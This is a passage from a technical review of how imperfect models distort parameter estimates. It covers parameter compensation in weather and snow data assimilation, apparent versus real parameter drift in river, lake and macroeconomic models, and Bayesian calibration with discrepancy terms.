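In Ruiz and Pulido's experiments, parameters fitted to six-hour forecasts also reduced the error throughout forecasts of up to ten days, close to the limit of predictability for weather systems. For most variables, the relative advantage grew with time. Moisture forecasts, however, were worse for the first day but better after that, possibly because more accurate winds carried the moisture to the right places.

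They also compared parameter estimation with bias correction, which estimates the model's systematic error from the filter's recent corrections and subtracts it from the forecast. The two methods improved the analysis by similar amounts, but parameter estimation improved the ten-day forecasts more. Combining them worked best in both tests, but parameter estimation added less when bias correction was already in use, so the two were partly removing the same errors.

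Unlike parameter estimation, bias correction also reduced the systematic error in moisture. It can adjust each variable separately at every location, whereas changing any of the three global parameters affects all the variables at once. A change in TRCNV that improves the upper-atmosphere wind necessarily alters moisture near the ground too.

### Similar states, different parameters

In Ruiz and Pulido's main experiment, the estimates were wrong but reproducible. In *Parameter estimation in ensemble based snow data assimilation*, Su, Yang and colleagues (2010) found a case in which the estimate depended on a setting of the filter. They simulated one winter's snow at a single location. Every two days, they gave the filter an artificial measurement of the water stored in the snow, with a typical error of 20 mm.

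The model needs a formula for how much of the ground is white at a given snow depth, because snow reflects sunlight and a larger white area melts more slowly. The simulated truth used one formula, with an exponent α of 1.6. The flawed model used another:

cover = h / (10Z + h)

Here h is the snow depth and Z is the ground roughness, which the filter estimated. The two formulas vary differently with depth, so a Z that makes them agree at one depth will generally be wrong at others.

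To keep the parameter responsive to new data, Su and colleagues set a minimum for its standard deviation and added random variation whenever the ensemble became narrower. They repeated the experiment with different minimums, expressed here as multiples of the parameter's starting value. The errors are averages over the season, and the parameter values are those at its end:

| Minimum spread | Correct formula: snow error (mm) | Correct formula: α | Wrong formula: snow error (mm) | Wrong formula: Z |
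|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 7.49 | 1.72 | 19.96 | 0.0042 |
| 1/2 | 11.36 | 1.73 | 8.86 | 0.0070 |
| 3/4 | 8.08 | 1.77 | 8.61 | 0.0090 |
| 1 | 7.68 | 1.78 | 8.63 | 0.0108 |
| 3/2 | 7.71 | 1.81 | 8.62 | 0.0142 |

With the correct formula, α always ended slightly above its true value. When the formula was wrong, Z doubled between the second row and the last, but the snow error barely changed. Over a wider set of minimums, from an eighth to three times the starting value, the final Z varied by a factor of 14.

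The snow errors alone do not reliably show which formula is wrong. In the second row, the wrong formula has the smaller error. But the difference in Z matters for anything that depends on snow cover. With five centimetres of snow, a Z of 0.0070 implies that snow covers 42% of the ground, and 0.0142 implies 26%.

The gain formula may explain why the setting matters so much. A higher minimum spread increases the covariance between the parameter and the prediction, so each innovation moves the parameter further. The speed of correction has little effect on the final estimate if one value of Z is right at every depth, but it matters if the best Z changes as the snow builds up and melts. Su and colleagues offer the related hypothesis that structural error weakens the connection between the observations and the parameter.

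Su and colleagues caution that they tested one simple fault at one location, but Ruiz and Pulido saw the same sensitivity in their atmosphere model. When they held the spread of the parameters constant, the estimates changed with the spread they chose. The estimates were much steadier when they derived the spread from the uncertainty of the state, as they did for their main results.

Neither result is a defect of filters in general. Schirber, Klocke and colleagues (2013), in *Parameter estimation using data assimilation in an atmospheric general circulation model*, estimated four convection parameters of the much more detailed climate model ECHAM6. When the model was perfect and the filter estimated one parameter at a time, all four returned to their default values. Estimating several parameters together can still give wrong values, even with a perfect model. In the snow study, the filter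 estimated α together with the snow's capacity to hold liquid water. It recovered α but left the capacity near 0.06, when the true value was 0.01.

### Compensation as tuning

Some modellers estimate parameters because the model is imperfect. Ruckstuhl investigated this way of dealing with model error in a thesis on regional forecasting at the German Weather Service. When a forecaster shifts a tuning parameter, the shift only needs to improve the forecast.

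Experiments with models other than SPEEDY also support this view. In *Techniques to account for and reduce model inadequacy in ensemble-based filters*, Khade (2008) let the parameters of the Ikeda map, a chaotic system with two variables, vary with the state. This compensated for some, but not all, of the structural error and lowered both analysis and forecast errors. Tuning the convection scheme of NOGAPS, a global weather model, also compensated for only part of the structural error. Khade suggests using tuning to find which processes in a model have large errors.

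That use requires care because the filter may move a parameter that does not belong to the faulty process. In SPEEDY, the three convection parameters started with the wrong values, and the filter moved them further from the truth because of errors in diffusion, condensation and surface exchange. A modeller who took the shift as evidence about convection would have changed the convection scheme in the wrong direction.

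The benefit also depends on how severe the model error is. *Sequential Bayesian parameter-state estimation in dynamical systems with noisy and incomplete observations* (2025) fitted a model of the wrong form to a chaotic system, with extra process noise to compensate. The method handled small to moderate errors, though its estimates were less accurate around some peaks and troughs, and its predictions degraded more because chaos amplifies small errors. According to the paper, performance may degrade significantly if the model's rules are constant while the real system's rules change substantially.

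The nine fixed errors in SPEEDY were the same while the filter estimated the parameters and while Ruiz and Pulido tested the forecasts. The ten-day results therefore show that compensation can last far longer than the six hours between observations, but they don't show that it would survive a change in the processes it compensates for. Ruiz and Pulido recommend keeping parameters within a range set by experts, and they write that parameter estimation is no substitute for a better understanding of the physics.

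A modeller who needs the parameters to keep their meaning can instead accept a worse fit. Yang and colleagues do this for a climate model with 34 uncertain parameters, which they calibrate in batches instead of with a filter. They exclude observed quantities that the model cannot reproduce at any parameter setting, even after allowing for uncertainty in the observations and in the fast approximation used in place of the model. In their controlled experiments, the usual alternative of tolerating a larger mismatch biased the parameters towards compensation.

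Neighbouring regions often carry information similar to that in the excluded data, with less structural error. Some of the resulting parameter settings also matched observations better than the model's defaults did. But the method can't detect, and so can't exclude, an error that a parameter absorbs completely, as *a* could at *x* = 5, because no mismatch remains.

### A limit on the state error

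Observations keep correcting a filter even if its dynamics are wrong and its parameters stay fixed. *An Operator-Theoretic Analysis of Nonlinear Filtering Under Model Misspecification* (González, Akyıldız and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on how far such a filter can stray in the long run from an ideal filter that has the true dynamics and receives the same observations. The paper measures this gap by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two filters give to any event. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

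Let ε be the largest distance that one step of the wrong dynamics can create between two predictions that start from the same distribution. Let C be the largest fraction of an existing distance that can remain after a prediction and a correction. If e(t) is the expected distance at step t, then

e(t) ≤ C e(t−1) + ε

Repeating this step gives the sum ε(1 + C + C² + …), so in the long run the expected distance is at most

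ε / (1 − C)

The wrong dynamics add error at every step, but the total stays limited because old errors fade.

The result allows the model to be wrong, but it requires C to be below 1 and the observation equation to be correct, which rules out a faulty thermometer. Corrections must also not move the two filters further apart on average, as they sometimes can even when both filters receive the same data. González and colleagues prove that corrections cannot do this for a single variable with Gaussian predictions if the wrong filter's forecast variance is at least as large as the ideal filter's. The guarantee no longer holds if the wrong filter is overconfident. In one of their examples, the ideal forecast has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the wrong forecast has a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.1, and the correction increases the expected distance slightly, by 0.004. If the wrong forecast's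 variance is 0.25 instead, the correction reduces the expected distance, so the variance condition is sufficient but not necessary.

The limit is informative only if C + ε is below 1, because total variation distance cannot exceed 1. The system with the missing inflow shows how demanding this condition is. Suppose a stays fixed at 0.9 and both the real dynamics and the model include random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The missing inflow then gives an ε of 0.38. If the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.35, C is about 0.33 and the limit is 0.57, while direct calculation gives an actual long-run distance of 0.13. If the standard deviation of the measurement error is 1.3, C rises to about 0.74 and the limit to 1.4, which is too high to be informative, while the actual distance is 0.38.

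The theorem assumes that the filter's dynamics are wrong and that the filter does not learn better ones. González and colleagues mention parameter estimation as a separate approach, which tries to reduce the mismatch instead of measuring its consequences. Adding the parameter a to the state would not usefully extend the guarantee. The prediction step leaves a constant parameter unchanged, so it does not bring two different distributions of that parameter closer together. The distance between them also could not stay small. With enough data, a filter that includes the inflow concentrates its distribution of a around 0.9, and one without it around a different, pseudo-true value. Once the two distributions no longer overlap, their distance is 1, even if both filters track x accurately.

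## Telling a missing process from a parameter that really changes

A parameter estimate that keeps moving after a filter has had time to settle has two possible explanations. In real drift, the quantity behind the parameter changes, as when a pipe corrodes and carries less water. In apparent drift, that quantity stays constant, but the equation is wrong, and the parameter value that best compensates for the error changes with conditions. Real drift calls for a filter that tracks the parameter, whereas apparent drift calls for correcting the equation.

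### One series, two explanations

The system with the missing inflow follows x′ = 0.9x + 1 exactly, and the model is still x′ = ax. The value of a that reproduces a single step is

a = x′/x = 0.9 + 1/x

If x starts at 2, it rises towards 10, where the inflow of 1 balances the loss of a tenth of x. The local estimate of a is 1.4 at x = 2, 1.1 at x = 5 and 1.0 at x = 10. A filter that treats a as constant combines all the steps so far, so its estimate lags behind the local one. After ten steps, least squares gives 1.09, while the latest step alone gives 1.04. Both estimates fall as x rises, although the inflow and the loss rate stay constant.

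Now suppose that there is no inflow and that a really falls from 1.4 to 1.0 along the same path. Every value of x is the same as before. A varying parameter can reproduce any series of positive numbers exactly, because a can equal the ratio of each value to the previous one. More precise readings of the same rise would therefore not distinguish the two cases.

Because x and time increase together, any pattern in x is also a pattern in time. A disturbance can separate the two. Suppose someone removes 6 units when x has reached 10. If the model is missing an inflow, x then goes from 4 to 4.6, which gives a local estimate of 1.15 for a. If a has really fallen to 1.0, x stays at 4. A second run that starts at 20 would also help, because with a missing inflow the local estimate of a would rise from 0.95 towards 1.0.

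The difference matters most if the inflow stops. At x = 10, the fitted model has a = 1.0 and predicts no change, but x actually falls to 9 after one step, 5.9 after five and 3.5 after ten. A filter that kept running would lower its estimate of a from 1.0 towards 0.9. Because the true value was 0.9 all along, this would correct an existing error in the estimate, not track a change in a.

A plot of the local estimates against 1/x would have revealed the inflow beforehand. The points lie on a straight line with an intercept of 0.9 and a slope of 1, and multiplying that line by x gives the true equation. The same plot can be misleading when the data are noisy. Suppose a is 1 and there is no inflow, so x stays at 10, and each reading has an independent error. A reading that is too low raises both 1/x and the ratio of the next reading to it, so the points have a slope of about 10, which would be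 mistaken for a large inflow. The plot is useful only if x varies by much more than the measurement error.

### What the warning signs miss

#### Biased or correlated innovations

If a model and its assumed variances are right, the innovations average zero and are uncorrelated over time. In *Model Structure Identification from Experimental Data*, Beck (1979) considers a model structure adequate when the innovations have these properties and the estimates of supposedly constant parameters stabilize. *Dissolved Oxygen Dynamics of a Stream* (1984) applied such innovation tests to eight models of how plants in a small Danish stream respond to light.

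During the rise from 2 to 10, the lagging estimate of a is an average of earlier local values, all higher than the next one. After the first step, the filter therefore always predicts too large an x, and every innovation is negative, with the eleventh at about −0.36. If the model were correct, the correlation between neighbouring innovations in a series of a hundred would be within 0.2 of zero about 95% of the time, so a long run of one sign stands out.

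However, the same run would occur if a were really falling, and an instrument that reads low could also cause it. Once x has settled at 10, the estimate of a converges to 1.0 and the innovations average zero again, so the model passes the test although its equation still lacks the inflow. Letting a vary more freely would shrink the innovations and hide the fault sooner.

#### Estimates that follow the state

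A relationship between the parameter estimate and the state x, such as 0.9 + 1/x, points to a specific fault, which a run of negative innovations does not. But the relationship appears only if x varies, because if x stays near 10, the estimate stays near 1.0. Over a single season, many quantities also rise and fall together, so an estimate may correlate with several of them when at most one is the cause.

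#### Estimates that depend on the observations

Suppose two copies of the system, run side by side at x = 2 and x = 10, give estimates of 1.4 and 1.0 for a at the same moment. If both copies share the same a, no change over time can explain the difference. Estimates from different periods can't rule out such a change. The atmospheric experiment in which moisture observations alone gave different convection parameters does rule it out, since only the choice of observations differed.

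Agreement is less informative, because two copies that are both at x = 5 agree on the wrong value, 1.1. Disagreement can also come from a faulty instrument, even when the dynamics are right.

#### Implausible values

If a is the share of x that survives each step, it cannot exceed 1, so estimates of 1.4 and 1.1 are impossible. But in the run that starts at 20, the estimates lie between 0.95 and 1.0, which is plausible but still wrong. Capping the filter's estimates at 1 would remove the impossible values but not their cause. The remaining sign of a problem would then be an estimate that stays at the cap.

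### Drifting parameters in rivers and lakes

In 1976, Beck and Young used parameter drift to test a model's structure while studying pollution in the River Cam in eastern England. They studied biochemical oxygen demand (BOD), the oxygen that bacteria use as they break down organic matter in the water. The classic model assumes that BOD decays at a rate proportional to its concentration.

In Beck's account, the filter started with a decay rate of 0.32 per day and treated it as constant. Over a record of about 80 days, the estimate never settled and changed considerably around day 40. The weather at that time was warm and sunny and the river was low, which favours algae, and dead algae add to BOD. If a source adds s units per day to a concentration x, a model without the source finds a decay rate of

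k − s/x

where k is the true rate. This has the same form as 0.9 + 1/x, with the sign reversed because k measures loss.

Beck added a source that could vary freely over time and let the filter estimate it. In *Water Quality Modeling*, Beck (1987) compares this estimate with a concentration of dead algae simulated from hours of sunlight, and suggests that the source is proportional to that concentration.

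The drift might instead have come from the way BOD is measured in the laboratory. Technicians keep river water in a sealed, dark bottle for five days and record how much oxygen disappears. Live algae in the bottle also use oxygen, so they raise the reading even if they add nothing to the BOD of the river. Beck could not decide between the two explanations with the data from the Cam. The drift showed that something was missing, but not whether it belonged in the dynamics equation or the observation equation.

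#### From drift to a new equation

Beck's 1987 review sets out the general procedure. The modeller first assumes that every parameter is constant and adds no artificial noise to them. This makes the test strict, because a parameter that is allowed to vary can hide a fault in the model. If an estimate drifts anyway, the modeller lets that parameter vary randomly and looks for another quantity that varies with it. The modeller then writes that relationship into the model and repeats the strict test. The revision succeeds if the new parameters stay constant.

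Whitehead's study of the Bedford Ouse, another English river, followed this pattern closely. The estimated rate at which ammonium turned into nitrite and nitrate varied inversely with the river's flow. Whitehead replaced the constant rate with α′/flow, and the estimates of α′ were roughly constant.

This example also complicates the distinction between real and apparent drift. The conversion rate may really have changed from day to day, but it changed with a quantity that the equation could include. Adding such a quantity to a model can replace a changing parameter with a constant relationship.

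Lake Balaton in Hungary gave a less tidy result. The model described how wind stirs up sediment and how the sediment settles again:

dx/dt = −fx + gu

Here x is the concentration of suspended solids, u is the wind speed, and f and g govern settling and stirring. The data ran from May to October 1979. Both parameters drifted during the last 45 days, while the model persistently overestimated the concentration. Beck considered this drift significant because the filter's gain was small by then, so only large and persistent errors could move the estimates. But since both drifted, it was hard to tell which of the two processes the model described wrongly.

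The lake is about 70 kilometres long and 10 wide, so wind direction was a natural factor to test. Using only the component of the wind that blows across the lake reduced the errors, although this did not fit the more obvious ideas about how wind acts on such a lake. The background concentration was then estimated separately at five depths. At 1.3 metres, it seemed to follow chlorophyll, a measure of algae, for the first two thirds of the record. At 4 metres, just above the lake bed, it loosely followed temperature. Adding temperature to the model improved it only marginally, and adding chlorophyll did not work. A correlation with a drifting parameter therefore only suggests a missing process, which still has to be tested in a revised model.

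Beck acknowledges that the method has no clear threshold for a significant drift and that its results depend on noise variances the user chooses more or less arbitrarily. It also works poorly when the model contains unmeasured quantities, because the filter can adjust those instead of the parameters. The method failed on a larger model of oxygen, BOD and algae in the Bedford Ouse because Beck could not determine which part of the model was at fault.

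#### Parameters as random processes

Later work included parameter variation in the statistical model. Stigter and Beck (1995) sought a more systematic procedure with a modified extended Kalman filter, the nonlinear filter used in the earlier studies. Reichert and Mieleitner (2009), in *Analyzing input and structural uncertainty of nonlinear dynamic models*, used parameters that vary randomly over time to study errors in a model's inputs as well as its structure.

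The software package *timedeppar* implements this idea with Ornstein-Uhlenbeck processes, which fluctuate randomly but tend to return to an average. It estimates the properties of these processes together with the constant parameters. The data can therefore help determine how much a parameter varies, which users of Beck's method had to decide themselves.

Some of that variation may have no pattern to discover. Reichert, Ammann and Fenicia (2020), in *Potential and Challenges of Investigating Intrinsic Uncertainty of Hydrological Models*, point out that the same recorded rainfall on seemingly the same catchment does not produce the same streamflow. One reason is that the records miss how rain varies from place to place. A parameter that varies with such unrecorded detail will not correlate with any measured quantity, and no model revision based on the existing data would make it constant.

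### A fault in one region

Some models are wrong only under certain conditions. For example, a friction law may hold at moderate speeds and fail near standstill. *Where Is My Physics Wrong?* (Wang, 2026) presents LISDD, a method for finding such faults by looking for changes across operating conditions instead of over time.

The test system is a simulated oscillator whose known physics is a linear law with two parameters, stiffness and damping. An extra force, proportional to the cube of the position, acts only at distances between 1.7 and 2.7 from the centre, within a range that extends to 3.3. A fit to all the data partly absorbs this force into the stiffness, which is another case of parameter compensation.

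LISDD first fits the linear law while ignoring the points it fits worst. It then divides the range of positions into bins and flags those whose errors are too large to be noise. It refits the law on the remaining bins and repeats the check until the flagged bins stop changing. Within the flagged region, it tries combinations of candidate terms and keeps the smallest combination that predicts held-out data nearly as well as the best.

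The final step tests whether the missing term is real. The method chooses the region and the term using one part of the data and tests them on another, because a term chosen for its fit will look significant on the data used to choose it.

In the simulations, the error in the stiffness was 0.002 with LISDD and 0.43 with three methods that fitted the physics to the whole range. LISDD also identified the cubic term every time. The forecast error was 1.35 for the uncorrected model, 0.78 with LISDD, 0.92 with the best of the other corrections, and 0.30 with a correction that used the true region and term.

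These results depend on the true term being among the candidates and on part of the range being free of faults, both of which the simulation ensured by design. Wang reports that performance degrades as the faulty region widens, and that without a fault-free region the method reports no fault. That is a serious limitation for the system with the missing inflow, because the inflow acts at every x. A modeller could take the absence of a flagged region as evidence that the equation is right.

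### The Lucas critique

Economists face a version of this problem in which the people described by a model react to the policy it is meant to evaluate. Robert Lucas set out the argument in 1976. It has three premises:

1. People's decisions depend partly on what they expect to happen.
2. Their expectations depend on the policy rule in force, and they revise them when the rule changes.
3. The coefficients of an equation fitted to past behaviour reflect decisions that people took under the old rule.

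A new rule can therefore change the coefficients, so the equation may mispredict the rule's effects, however well it fits past data.

Suppose 80% of one year's inflation typically carries over into the next, and workers know this and ask for raises that match the inflation they expect. An economist fits an equation to past data and finds that raises equal 0.8 times last year's inflation. The central bank then adopts a stricter rule, under which only 30% carries over. After a year of 10% inflation, the equation predicts raises of 8%, but workers who understand the new rule ask for 3%.

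The second premise is the most disputable in practice. If workers take years to notice the new rule, the coefficient changes slowly and the old equation remains useful for a while. We also cannot tell from the argument how large the change will be.

Many economists responded by building models from preferences and technology, which they expected to stay the same when policy changes. In these dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, households and firms plan ahead in an economy subject to random shocks. *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?* (Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez, 2008) uses "structural" as economists do, for a parameter that stays the same under an intervention. It cites Leonid Hurwicz, who stressed in 1962 that whether a parameter is structural depends on which interventions one has in mind. A value of a = 1.0 would count as structural near x = 10 for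 someone who never expects the inflow to change.

Cogley (2008), in *Comment on "How Structural Are Structural Parameters?"*, connects the Lucas critique to pseudo-true values. Suppose a very long record has one change of policy in the middle. If the model is correct, estimates from both halves converge to the same preferences and technology, and only the parameters of the policy rule differ. If the model is wrong, each half has its own pseudo-true values, and there is no reason to expect only the policy parameters to differ, so preferences would appear to shift even if they had stayed the same.

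#### A discount factor that follows the population

Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez illustrate apparent drift with an artificial economy. Its people live for two periods, working when young and living off their savings when old. An economist fits a model with a single household that lives forever, and estimates the discount factor β, which measures how much people value future consumption relative to present consumption. If the population grows at a constant rate γ and capital receives a share α of income, the estimate converges to

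[β/(1 + β)] × [(1 − α)/α] × (1 + γ)⁻²

The true β is 0.96 throughout and α is 0.3. The formula estimates β at about 1.12 when the population grows by 1% per period and 1.04 when it grows by 5%. In the simulation, the growth rate changed every 50 periods and the estimate moved with it. These estimates are also implausible because a discount factor above 1 means that people value future consumption more than present consumption. An economist who noticed only the drift might conclude that people had become less patient.

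#### Price setting in the United States

Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez then estimated a DSGE model of the US economy on 184 quarters of data, from 1955 to 2000. The data covered output growth, hours worked, inflation, the central bank's interest rate and the relative price of investment goods. They let selected parameters drift, usually one at a time, and tracked them using a particle filter, which represents uncertainty with many simulated samples.

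The central bank's response to inflation was weak until the early 1970s and rose steeply after Paul Volcker became chair of the Federal Reserve in 1979. This pattern agreed with earlier studies. It could be real drift in the parameter, since policymakers can change their minds.

The drift in price setting was more surprising. The model uses Calvo pricing, in which a fixed share of firms, chosen at random, can set a new optimal price each quarter. The others can only partly adjust their old prices for past inflation. When the share was free to drift, the average time between optimal price changes was long in the late 1950s, fell during the 1960s and began to rise again in the late 1970s. It was generally shorter when inflation was higher.

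A natural explanation is that firms have reason to reconsider their prices more often when other prices rise quickly, because an outdated price then costs them more. The share would then depend on inflation, much as the estimate of a depends on x. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez took the result as a strong indication that the model of price setting is misspecified, and recommended studying models in which firms choose when to change prices. They also mentioned that the share may drift because it compensates for influences on inflation that the model omits, such as energy prices and exchange rates.

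Cogley objected to letting one parameter drift at a time. The policy rule stayed constant while the price-setting parameters drifted, although the same paper had found a large change in policy. Suppose stricter policy made inflation return to its target faster after the early 1980s. A model with a constant policy rule cannot reproduce this directly, but it can come closer if the parameter for how strongly firms adjust prices for past inflation changes. That parameter would then drift because the policy rule was held constant. The choice of which parameter to free can thus determine which part of the model appears to be at fault. Beck's procedure has the same problem.

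Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez acknowledge the limitation and explain that freeing several parameters at once would have taken much more computing time and given unstable estimates. They also held the size of the economy's random shocks constant, and note that a change in that size could produce spurious drift.

Cogley and Argia Sbordone had reached a different result with a model in which the long-run trend of inflation drifts but the price-setting parameters are constant. The model's inflation forecasts had a correlation of 0.979 with those of a flexible statistical model. A close fit alone would not show that the model is right, since compensation can produce one too. But their estimates also implied that a typical price lasts 4.1 months, close to the 4.4 months that other researchers had found in records of individual prices, which were not used in the fit.

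Schorfheide (2008), in *Comment on "How Structural Are Structural Parameters?"*, questioned how well the data identify the drift. In the simplest approximation of the model, changes in the share of firms that reset their prices have no effect, so the estimates rely on finer nonlinear effects. The timing also matched imperfectly, since the estimated probability that a firm keeps its old price was lowest in 1965, many years before the estimated inflation target peaked.

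Schorfheide then fitted a similar model with constant parameters to three separate periods:

| Period | Probability of not resetting a price in a quarter | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1955–1969 | 0.78 | 0.73–0.83 |
| 1970–1979 | 0.57 | 0.37–0.74 |
| 1987–2004 | 0.79 | 0.73–0.85 |

These probabilities mean that firms changed prices about every 4.5, 2.3 and 4.8 quarters on average. Firms appear to have changed prices more often in the high-inflation 1970s, as Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez had found, even though all the other estimated parameters, including those for policy, could also differ between periods.

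Yet the change mattered little for one important prediction. Schorfheide calculated how output and inflation respond to an unexpected quarter-point cut in the interest rate. Because other parameters had also shifted, the ratio of the two responses was similar in all three periods, with largely overlapping intervals. An economist who needed only this ratio could have used any of the three sets of estimates. But a single unexpected cut leaves the policy rule in place, and the Lucas critique concerns changes to the rule itself.

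## Discrepancy terms in Bayesian calibration

A calibration that assumes the equations are right can only attribute a systematic misfit to the parameters or the state. In *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001), Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed adding an unknown function to the model's output to represent the misfit separately. The method became one of the most widely used for calibrating imperfect models. It predicts well within the range of the data but does not by itself recover physical parameters, because the data determine only the sum of the model's output and the added function.

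### The Kennedy-O'Hagan equation

For a reading y_i taken at setting x_i, the equation is

y_i = f(x_i, θ) + δ(x_i) + ε_i

Here f(x, θ) is the model's output at its best parameter value, δ is the discrepancy term and ε is measurement noise. The first two terms sum to the real average output ζ(x). For the simple machine with its true slope of 0.65, δ represents the work lost to friction and other causes, and is about −0.03 at an effort of 1 and −0.43 at an effort of 4. The original equation also multiplied the model's output by an unknown factor, which most later work sets to 1, according to Sung and Tuo's *A review on computer model calibration*.

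Bayesian calibration needs a prior for everything unknown, which now includes a whole function. Kennedy and O'Hagan used a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of settings are jointly normal. The mean is often zero, so the modeller expects no bias in either direction. A common choice for the covariance is

Cov[δ(x), δ(x′)] = τ² exp[−γ(x − x′)²]

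The parameter τ sets the typical size of the discrepancy, and γ sets how quickly the correlation between discrepancies at two settings falls with distance. If γ is 1, the correlation is 0.78 for settings half a unit apart and 0.02 for settings two units apart. The prior favours smooth functions but doesn't require the modeller to choose a formula.

When the model runs quickly, the fitting goes as follows:

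1. Choose priors for θ, τ, γ and the noise variance σ².
2. For a candidate θ, run the model at every observed setting and subtract its output from the readings. This gives a list of residuals, r(θ).
3. Calculate how probable those residuals are. Under the assumptions, they are jointly normal with mean zero and covariance C = K + σ²I, where K contains the covariances of the discrepancy and I is the identity matrix. Apart from a constant, their log-likelihood is −½ log|C| − ½ r(θ)ᵀC⁻¹r(θ).
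4. Combine the likelihood with the priors and repeat for many candidates, usually with a Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithm, which visits values in proportion to their posterior probability.
5. To predict reality at a new setting x, add the discrepancy that the residuals imply to the model's output, f(x, θ) + k(x)ᵀC⁻¹r(θ), where k(x) contains the covariances between δ(x) and the discrepancy at the observed settings. Average the result over the sampled values.

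Step 3 is the main difference from least squares, which in effect sets K to zero and scores residuals by their size alone. With a discrepancy term, ten neighbouring residuals of +0.1 count much less against a candidate θ than ten that alternate between +0.1 and −0.1, because a smooth discrepancy could easily produce the first pattern.

Some models take too long to run repeatedly during calibration, so modellers fit a second Gaussian process, called an emulator, to a limited number of runs and use it in place of the model. Sung and Tuo note that fitting both Gaussian processes together can add to the confounding between the parameters θ and the discrepancy δ. One remedy, known as modularization, is to fit the emulator to the model runs first and keep it fixed while estimating θ and δ.

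### Confounding of parameter and discrepancy

Suppose that unlimited data have revealed the real function ζ(x) exactly. The proof that they still don't determine θ takes two lines. For any θ at all, define

δ_θ(x) = ζ(x) − f(x, θ)

Then f(x, θ) + δ_θ(x) = ζ(x) at every x.

Every parameter value therefore fits the data perfectly when paired with its own discrepancy, so any preference between values must come from the priors. *Bayesian Calibration of Inexact Computer Models* (Plumlee, 2017) cites a theoretical result that the most probable θ still depends on the prior for δ even with very many observations.

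The simple machine illustrates the effect of the prior. Suppose an engineer's prior for the slope β has a mean of 0.65, which is the true value, and a standard deviation of 0.1. The prior for the discrepancy at an effort of 4 has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2. The engineer measures the output at that effort enough times to average out the noise, and finds 2.167. The prior mean of β implies an output of 2.6, which leaves a shortfall of 0.433 to explain.

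The prior variance of 4β is 0.16 and that of δ(4) is 0.04, so Bayes' rule assigns 80% of the shortfall to the slope and 20% to the discrepancy. The estimate of β moves from its correct value to 0.563. Its standard deviation is 0.045, and further readings at this effort cannot reduce it. If the engineer had given the discrepancy a standard deviation of 0.4, the shortfall would have split evenly and the estimate would have been 0.596. The output at an effort of 4 is the same in both cases, so it can't show which prior was better. A filter uses the same arithmetic to divide an innovation between state and parameter.

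Readings at other settings provide less information about a parameter than the same number of independent readings would. *An improved approach to Bayesian computer model calibration and prediction* (Gu and Wang, 2017) simulates 200 readings of a quantity whose model is a single constant θ. The true θ was 0, and all the variation came from a Gaussian process that was known exactly. When the process varied slowly, the data were on average only about 2.5 times as probable under θ = 0 as under θ = 1, a log-likelihood difference of 0.93. Two independent readings would have given an expected difference of 1, and 200 would have given 100. A slowly varying discrepancy looks much like a change in the constant, so the readings provided little information about θ even though the prior for the discrepancy was correct.

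### The simple machine with a discrepancy term

Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan added a zero-mean Gaussian process to the straight line y = βx. According to O'Hagan's (2014) summary in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, this discrepancy term made the posterior for the slope much wider. The posterior no longer converged on a wrong value as data accumulated, but it did not become more precise either, and it still missed the true value of 0.65.

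The posterior was centred even further from the true slope of 0.65 than the estimate without a discrepancy term. *Physical Parameter Calibration* gives posterior means of 0.535 from 31 readings and 0.533 from 61, whereas least squares without a discrepancy term converges to about 0.566. This is probably because the prior makes small, level discrepancies more probable than large, sloping ones. A slope of 0.65 requires a discrepancy that falls steadily from zero to −0.43 across the range of the data, while a slope of 0.535 requires only a low hump that never exceeds 0.11. The average slope of the real curve between efforts of 0.2 and 4 is 0.536, so an estimate near this value removes almost all the overall tilt from the discrepancy.

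Prediction inside the range of the data works well despite the wrong slope. At an effort of 1.5, the machine delivers 0.907 units of work. A slope of 0.535 gives 0.803 and needs a discrepancy of 0.104, while a slope of 0.65 gives 0.975 and needs −0.068. The model output and discrepancy add up to 0.907 in both cases, so the posterior can predict the work delivered without identifying which slope and discrepancy are right. O'Hagan finds that this prediction improves with more data.

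At an effort of 6, outside the range of the readings, more data didn't help. O'Hagan still considers the prediction there acceptable but notes that it gets worse at higher efforts. Far from the data, the Gaussian process returns to its mean of zero and leaves only the calibrated line. At an effort of 20, a line with a slope of 0.535 predicts 10.7 units of work, but the machine would deliver 6.5. The prediction interval is wide, though O'Hagan warns that it may still be too narrow.

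#### Constraints at the origin

Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan then built some knowledge of the machine into the prior. They required the discrepancy to satisfy four conditions:

δ(0) = 0, δ′(0) = 0, δ′(0.5) < 0, δ′(1.5) < 0

The discrepancy now has zero value and zero slope at the origin, and it is decreasing at two higher efforts. The mean estimates rose to 0.641 with 31 readings and 0.638 with 61.

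These conditions are so effective because each one ties β to the slope of the real curve. The discrepancy δ(x) is ζ(x) − βx, so its slope is ζ′(x) − β. The condition δ′(0) = 0 therefore makes β equal to the real curve's slope at the origin, which is how O'Hagan defines the true value of 0.65. The condition at 0.5 requires β to exceed the real curve's slope there, 0.619, so it rules out both 0.535 and 0.566. The condition at 1.5 only requires β to exceed 0.562. The real curve's slope near zero still has to be estimated from the data, and the output is small there, so some error remains.

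These conditions require a modeller to know that the machine produces nothing without effort, that its losses are negligible at very low effort, and that they grow as the effort rises. The second assumption is the most questionable. Suppose the machine also lost a tenth of its work to a slipping belt at every level of effort. The real curve would then start with a slope of 0.585, and the same conditions would lead to that value instead of 0.65. The modeller could not detect the mistake from measurements of effort and work, because a machine with a true β of 0.585 and no slipping belt would produce the same curve.

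The constraints work because they describe how the model fails. They require more knowledge than a plain Gaussian process does, but much less than a modeller would need to put the missing process into the equations. O'Hagan adds that extrapolation also requires knowledge of the discrepancy outside the range of the data, a requirement he calls "seriously challenging". Conditions on the losses at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5 provide little information about their size at an effort of 20.

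### Defining the parameter by its fit

Other statisticians removed the ambiguity by changing the definition of the parameter. Rui Tuo and C. F. Jeff Wu proposed L2 calibration, which takes the best parameter to be the one that minimises the total squared gap between model and reality:

θ_L2 = argmin ∫ [ζ(x) − f(x, θ)]² dx

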